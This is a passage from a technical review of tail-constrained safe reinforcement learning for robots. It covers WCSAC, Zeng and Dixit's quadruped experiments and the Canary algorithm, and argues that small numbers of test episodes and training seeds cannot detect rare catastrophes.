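SQRL reduces failures on the real task by letting the agent fail on the practice task first. Srinivasan and colleagues also tune the safety threshold on the practice task, because trying different values on the real task would be unsafe. Their proof that every policy the agent tries on the real task will stay within the threshold assumes that the critic is exact, the practice data cover every situation the agent later meets, and a safe action always exists. They state that they did not impose these assumptions in their experiments.

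In earlier work, a robot learns a separate policy for returning to its starting position and switches to that policy when it predicts trouble, which reduces the need for outside resets. SQRL still restarts the task after each failure, and the Safety Gym experiments restart it at the end of each episode. None of these studies tests a tail constraint on a robot that has to recover from its own violations throughout training.

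Günster and colleagues say that D-ATACOM remains difficult to train on real robots because the robot has to explore unsafe states to learn its risk estimate. WCSAC and its successors have the same problem.

### A tail-constrained robot outside simulation

The usual alternative is to train a policy in a simulator and then move it to a physical robot. Zeng and Dixit (2025) did this with a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*. Their algorithm modifies CPPO, so it constrains low returns and has no safety budget.

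Two changes to CPPO are meant to make training more stable. The first clips the correction for bad episodes, in the same way that PPO clips its main update, so one extreme episode can't change the policy too much. The second estimates the return from part of an episode plus a prediction of the rest, so the algorithm doesn't have to wait for every simulated robot to finish its episode.

Training used 2,048 simulated robots in parallel for 30,000 steps each, or about 61 million in total. The physical robot receives 50 commands per second, so it would have to walk continuously for about two weeks to collect as many. The simulation took 15 minutes, and falls during training could not damage a machine.

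Zeng and Dixit first tested policies with five values of α, and a plain PPO policy, in eight simulated settings that differed from the flat training ground. The policy with α = 0.05 had nearly twice PPO's mean return and tail return in two settings, one with drifting errors in the speed readings and one with delayed commands to the joints. Lower values of α also did better on rough ground and when something pushed the robot. With changed friction or outdated sensor readings, α = 0.25 was best. Plain PPO was best on a slope and when the strength of the joint motors varied. The abstract's claim of nearly twice the performance in unseen environments therefore describes the two best cases, not all eight.

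They then tested three policies on the physical robot, with 15 trials per policy on each surface. In the grass test, they hid soft cones under artificial turf and counted a trial as a success if the robot stayed on its feet and followed commands for 80 seconds.

| Surface | Policy | Successful trials | Reward per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | α = 0.05 | 100% | 1.05 |
| Flat ground | α = 0.25 | 100% | 1.31 |
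| Flat ground | PPO | 100% | 1.35 |
| Ramp | α = 0.05 | 55% | 0.95 |
| Ramp | α = 0.25 | 70% | 1.32 |
| Ramp | PPO | 30% | 1.18 |
| Grass | α = 0.05 | 85% | 1.01 |
| Grass | α = 0.25 | 60% | 1.14 |
| Grass | PPO | 55% | 1.09 |

The tail-constrained policies succeeded more often than PPO on both difficult surfaces, the ramp and grass. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. With 15 trials each, the largest gap is about 2.4 standard errors on the ramp and about 1.9 on grass.

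Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. Success rates of 30%, 55%, 70% and 85% are impossible with 15 trials, though possible with 20. On grass, PPO's average time before failure was 64.2 seconds with a standard deviation of 36.0, but if trials stopped at 80 seconds, the standard deviation could not be much above 32.

Zeng and Dixit measured failures on hardware but did not count falls separately. PPO tended to lose its balance, while the policy with α = 0.25 mostly drifted off the side of the ramp. The most cautious policy, with α = 0.05, failed in 45% of trials, and in two thirds of those failures (30% of all trials) it was unable to climb the ramp. A robot that stops at the bottom of a ramp has failed its task without doing anything unsafe, so this policy may have fallen much less often than it failed.

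The study also has no mean-constrained policy for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the tail objective was necessary. Motion-capture cameras around the room supplied the physical robot's speed, which a robot outdoors would have to estimate for itself.

Zeng and Dixit's final experiment shows that the method used to select a policy can cancel the benefit of a cautious one. The robot chose among the three policies as it walked, using a rule that tried each one and increasingly selected the one with the highest return. On the ramp, the rule settled within about two minutes on α = 0.25, the policy with the most successes. On grass, it ruled out α = 0.05, which had by far the highest success rate there but the lowest reward per second. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their rule does not account for risk or give preference to safer policies with lower reward.

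### The case for controlled benchmarks

Supporters of the benchmark results can reply that many engineered systems have known hazards, frequent cost labels and easy resets by design. A machine with a speed limit can measure its own speed. A warehouse robot can have a map of the areas it must avoid, and its operator can record each entry automatically. Manufacturers can often train such machines in simulators. Zeng and Dixit's robot learned to walk without any real falls during training.

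The reply is also right that a test of a tail objective should keep sensing, labels and resets the same for every agent, which a simulator makes possible. If researchers changed the camera, the labels and the objective together, they could not tell which change caused the result.

But a benchmark can isolate the objective under one set of conditions only. To find out whether the result holds elsewhere, researchers have to change one condition and repeat the comparison between tail and mean limits. The studies that relaxed a condition mostly omitted one side of that comparison:

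| Study | Condition relaxed | Compared tail and mean limits on cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Hogewind and colleagues | Camera instead of lidar | No, mean limit only |
| Günster and colleagues | Hazard partly hidden and moving | Yes, but not with the hazard fully visible |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | One label at a terminal failure | No, the worst-case baseline used reward |
| Zeng and Dixit | Physical robot, after training in simulation | No, tail limit on return against plain PPO |

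Researchers could test this without new hardware by training SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC on PointGoal1 with lidar and with a camera, tuning the mean budget so that both agents earn about the same reward. Repeating the lidar runs with a cost only when the agent first enters each hazard would test the effect of dense labels. In Günster and colleagues' navigation task, adding the second robot's joint angles to the observations would show whether hiding the arm removed WCSAC's advantage.

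## Whether the tests can detect rare catastrophes

Even if researchers ran those comparisons, they would learn little about very rare failures, because most of these studies test each policy for only a few hundred episodes. The "worst case" in worst-case soft actor-critic is the average of the worst tenth or half of episodes, which is much easier to measure than a failure that occurs once in a thousand episodes.

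### How rare a failure could appear in the tests

If a policy has a catastrophe with probability p in each episode, independently of the others, the chance that n test episodes contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a test of n episodes finds no catastrophes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the catastrophe rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/n.

| Test | Episodes | Upper bound if none had a catastrophe | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 failure |
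|---|---|---|---|
| One policy in the 2026 audit | 100 | 3% | 90% |
| WCSAC in StaticEnv, 2021 | 300 | 1% | 74% |
| WCSAC, journal version | 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| SpyGame | 10,000 | 0.03% | Under 0.01% |

If a failure occurs in an average of 1 in 1,000 episodes, a test needs about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Only the test on SpyGame, a toy problem, had that many episodes.

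In StaticEnv, the 30 worst of WCSAC-0.1's 300 episodes had a combined cost of about 430, so none came near the maximum of 1,000, which a robot would reach by spending the whole episode in the hazard. Maximum-cost episodes could still occur at a rate of up to 1%. At that rate, the true CVaR_0.1 would be at least 100, not the measured 14.3.

Tetteh and Fleming run 100 episodes per policy, so a CVaR_0.1 test can miss a bad tail completely. If a policy has a cost of 500 in 1% of episodes and no cost otherwise, its true CVaR_0.1 is 50, twice the budget. But 37% of 100-episode tests would contain no costly episode, and the policy would pass with a score of zero. Requiring all three training runs to pass makes this mistake less likely. However, the audit reuses its test seeds, so all three runs are tested on the same 100 layouts. This makes comparisons between policies fairer, but if a failure happens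 only in an unusual layout, all three tests can miss it together.

CVaR_0.5 can miss a rare catastrophe because it averages the worst half of all episodes. In the journal version of WCSAC, Yang and colleagues computed it from the worst 500 of 1,000 episodes. On PointGoal, the quantile agent had a CVaR_0.5 of 22.6 against a limit of 25. If one of those 500 episodes had instead had a cost of 1,000, CVaR_0.5 would have risen to about 24.6, and the agent would still have passed.

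### Why more episodes can't replace more training runs

The 300 StaticEnv episodes came from three trained policies and are evidence about those policies. A claim about the algorithm also covers the policies it would have produced with other random seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed an anecdote and lists the sources of variation between runs, including the network's initial weights, the agent's exploration and the order in which it draws stored data.

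Let B be the standard deviation of the true mean cost between runs, and W the standard deviation between episodes within a run. With S runs of E test episodes each, the variance of the overall average is

B²/S + W²/(S × E)

Adding episodes to each run reduces only the second term. If B = 30 and W = 60, three runs of 100 episodes each give a standard error of 17.7. Increasing this to 10,000 episodes per run lowers the standard error only to 17.3. Ten runs of 30 episodes each lower it to 10.1 with the same total of 300 episodes as the first case.

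Runs with identical settings can differ widely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten such runs of TRPO on HalfCheetah, split into two groups of five. A test comparing the groups' learning curves gave p = 0.0016, a false positive, since both groups used the same algorithm.

How many runs are enough depends on the size of the effect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning as a late stage of training for AI models, uses a standard formula for the number of runs per algorithm:

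n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between the algorithms. The two constants correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With σ = 0.05, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes 16 runs per algorithm, and detecting a difference of 0.02 takes 99.

The next table inverts the formula to show what conclusions the sample sizes in this literature can support. Its last column applies the reasoning about clean test episodes to whole training runs.

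| Training runs | 95% margin around the mean | Smallest difference detected 80% of the time | Possible share of unsafe runs if all tested runs were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5σ | 2.3σ | 63% |
| 5 | 1.2σ | 1.8σ | 45% |
| 10 | 0.7σ | 1.3σ | 26% |
| 30 | 0.4σ | 0.7σ | 10% |

The third column is too optimistic for three runs, because the formula treats σ as known. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that estimating the variance from the data adds uncertainty and widens the interval.

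Three runs can therefore establish only very large effects. In the audit, PPO-Lagrangian's CVaR_0.1 on HalfCheetah averaged 581 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 185. The 95% interval for the algorithm's average is about 18 to 1,140, which just includes the budget of 25. OQ-SAC was safe in every run on the same task, but that result is compatible with a failure rate above one half. So high a rate is unlikely, because the other agents with fixed multipliers were also safe there.

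These intervals assume that results from different runs roughly follow a bell curve. Safety results often don't. For example, two SAC-Lagrangian runs on Hopper were safe and the third was far over budget. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, warn that a test's stated error rates can be wrong when its assumptions don't hold.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends handling noisy benchmarks by reporting confidence intervals and the interquartile mean. Confidence intervals would help here, but the interquartile mean, a common remedy, would hide rare catastrophes because it drops the best and worst quarters of the scores. It is sensible for comparing typical performance, but in a safety test the failed run may be the most important result.

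### Rare violations and the Cantelli bound

Small samples also affect training, because an algorithm can respond only to the violations in its data. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) analyses this problem and proposes Canary, an algorithm designed to keep the share of episodes over budget below a chosen α. This constraint limits VaR_α.

They compare three ways of estimating, from a batch of N episodes, whether a policy meets such a limit. They judge each by its relative variance, which is the variance of the estimate divided by the square of the true value.

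- An indicator estimate counts the episodes over budget. If their true share is p, about pN episodes carry information, and the relative variance is proportional to 1/(pN).
- A CVaR estimate uses the costs in the worst fraction α. About αN episodes carry information, so the relative variance is proportional to 1/(αN).
- A Cantelli estimate uses the mean and variance of cost over the whole batch. If a share f of episodes has any cost at all, the relative variance is proportional to 1/(fN).

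With N = 100 and p = 0.001, most batches contain no violation, and the standard deviation of the estimated violation rate is about three times the rate itself. The error in the estimated policy gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy, scales the same way, so a CVaR limit with a very small α gives the agent a noisy signal about what to change. The Cantelli estimate doesn't depend on α in this way, and it can use nearly the whole batch if most episodes have some cost.

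Canary combines the mean μ and standard deviation σ of episodic cost through Cantelli's inequality, the same result that gave SDAC its guarantee for costs of unknown shape:

P(C > d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²), for μ < d

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most α gives the constraint

μ + σ × √((1 − α)/α) ≤ d

This constraint has the same form as SDAC's but uses a larger multiple of the standard deviation. For α = 0.02 the multiple is 7, compared with 2.4 in the formula for CVaR under a normal distribution. With a budget of 100 and a mean cost of 30, the standard deviation can be at most 10. The constraint is stricter than a limit on CVaR_α because it has to hold for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation.

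To train on the variance, Canary needs to divide the square of an episode's total cost among its steps. If the cost so far is y and the next step costs c, the square grows by c² + 2yc. If each unsafe step costs 1, the first adds 1, the second adds 3 and the third adds 5. Because the increase depends on y, the agent has to observe y as well.

Each update resembles CPO's but must meet both the Cantelli constraint and a limit of d on the mean cost. If no nearby policy meets both, the algorithm reduces the Cantelli violation while keeping the mean within its limit. If no nearby policy meets even the limit on the mean, it reduces the mean first.

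Tangri and Calliess also prove a bound on how much an update can violate the constraint. The bound does not account for estimation errors, and it grows without limit as the cost discount factor approaches 1. Their experiments used undiscounted costs, so the bound gives no guarantee for them.

The experiments tested Canary with α = 0.02 and 30 seeds on three tasks. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery, and its cost is the energy it uses. PointGoal is a custom version of PointGoal1. In IcyLake, the agent crosses a four-by-four grid and incurs a cost of 1 for each visit to an icy tile. The baselines included CPO with an indicator cost and CVaR-CPO, a related method with a CVaR limit.

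| Task (budget) | Agent | Episodes over budget | Runs that met the 2% limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt (150) | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt (150) | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt (150) | CPO, indicator | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt (150) | PPO | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| PointGoal (100) | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal (100) | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal (100) | CPO, indicator | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
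| PointGoal (100) | PPO | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| IcyLake (5.5) | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake (5.5) | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| IcyLake (5.5) | CPO, indicator | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake (5.5) | PPO | 30.8% | 0% | 1.00 |

Canary had the fewest violations on every task, and its violation rate varied least late in training. In a separate measurement on IcyLake, the relative variance of the indicator and CVaR estimates grew as α fell, while the relative variance of the Cantelli estimate stayed flat, as the theory predicts.

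Canary earned only 6% of PPO's reward on both EcoAnt and PointGoal. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO met the limit in as many runs as Canary and earned 60% more reward. None of the agents had an ordinary mean constraint, so the experiment can't show whether a lower mean budget would have done as well.

Cantelli's inequality also doesn't guarantee the violation rates below 2% that Canary achieved on EcoAnt and PointGoal. Every run on these two tasks ended without satisfying the Cantelli constraint, which requires the budget to be at least 7 standard deviations above the mean cost. The budget was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. At those distances, the inequality guarantees only that violation rates are at most 2.6% and 3.8%, so the lower observed rates depended on the actual shape of the cost distributions.

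For the same policies, a Gaussian distribution predicts violation rates about two million times lower than the observed rate on EcoAnt and 30,000 times lower on PointGoal. Tangri and Calliess compare this distribution with WCSAC's Gaussian critic, but that critic models the future cost from each state, not the total cost across episodes.

### Why a stable estimate can still miss a catastrophe

A 2% limit still allows one violation in 50 episodes. Tightening the limit to 1 in 1,000 raises the multiple of the standard deviation in Canary's constraint from 7 to 32. With a budget of 25 and a mean cost of 5, the standard deviation could then be at most 0.63, which few robots in a changing environment could achieve.

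Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that their method needs dense costs. If the only cost is a single label for a terminal failure, f is the failure rate itself, and the Cantelli estimate has as little data as the others.

A rare catastrophe can make the estimate unreliable even when every episode has some cost (f = 1). Suppose a policy costs 10 in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and 1,000 in the other. The rare episode accounts for 91% of the average squared cost. When that average is estimated from 100 episodes, its relative variance is about 8, nearly as high as the 10 for an estimate of how often the catastrophe occurs. The stability proof assumes that costs are not too unevenly spread among the episodes that have any, which excludes this case. EVO's fitted tail can extrapolate beyond the largest observed cost, but only if catastrophes follow the same pattern as ordinary violations.

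### Violations during training

Tests of a final policy also leave out what happened during training. Yang and colleagues say that their algorithm focuses on the final policy and that "we cannot ensure a safe training process".

A rare failure can be more likely to occur during training than during testing simply because training is longer. If an agent had a catastrophe in one episode out of 1,000 throughout a StaticEnv run, 100 tests of its final policy would probably show none. There would be a 95% chance of at least one during the run's 3,000 or more training episodes, and on a physical robot, the first might end the experiment.

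The violation rates for Canary come from the second half of training, so they are more informative about learning than a final test would be. But they exclude the first half, when the policy has had the least practice.

### Budget overruns and irreversible losses

The benchmark costs add up small harms. With cost capped at 1 per step, a robot that spends 26 steps in a hazard exceeds the budget of 25 by 1, even though the 26th step is no worse than the first. Yang and colleagues contrast their accumulated cost with the yes-or-no signal that earlier work on catastrophic events used.

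This cost scale doesn't suit irreversible losses. If a fall that destroyed the robot had a cost of 1 and ended the episode, a robot that fell every time would have an episodic cost of 1 and satisfy both the mean and tail constraints. If the designer raised the cost of a fall to 1,000, a CVaR_0.1 limit with a budget of 25 would allow a fall in one episode out of 400, assuming no other costs. Lowering the permitted rate to 1 in 100,000 would require a cost of 250,000 per fall, and the constraint would depend almost entirely on an event that the agent might never experience in training.

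### The case for measuring moderate tails

Supporters of tail constraints can answer that the published experiments address a more common problem than rare catastrophes. In the audit's first set of tests, the worst tenth of episodes had costs 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. One hundred episodes are enough to detect violations this frequent, because if 10% of episodes are over budget, the chance of seeing none in 100 is about 0.003%.

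Moderate overruns can also matter. A delivery robot causes practical problems if it drains its battery or spends several minutes in a restricted area on one trip in ten, even if nothing breaks. A CVaR_0.1 limit of 25 also gives some protection against extreme costs. It allows an episodic cost of 1,000 in at most 0.25% of episodes, compared with 2.5% under a mean limit of 25. Lowering the mean limit to 2.5 would also reduce that maximum to 0.25%.

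Reducing moderate violations may also make catastrophes rarer if both have the same cause. For example, a robot that gets stuck in hazards less often will probably also get stuck for very long periods less often. But a sensor fault or an unfamiliar obstacle might cause a catastrophe without any moderate violations first, in which case a better CVaR_0.1 would not show whether the risk had fallen.

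Detecting a fall in the violation rate from 10% to 5% takes about 440 episodes from each policy, with the same error rates as in the formula for training runs. Detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 47,000, or roughly 100 times as many. That may still be feasible in a fast simulator. The one used for Zeng and Dixit's walking robot ran the equivalent of 61,000 episodes of 1,000 steps in 15 minutes. However, a larger test can reveal only the kinds of failure that the simulator includes.
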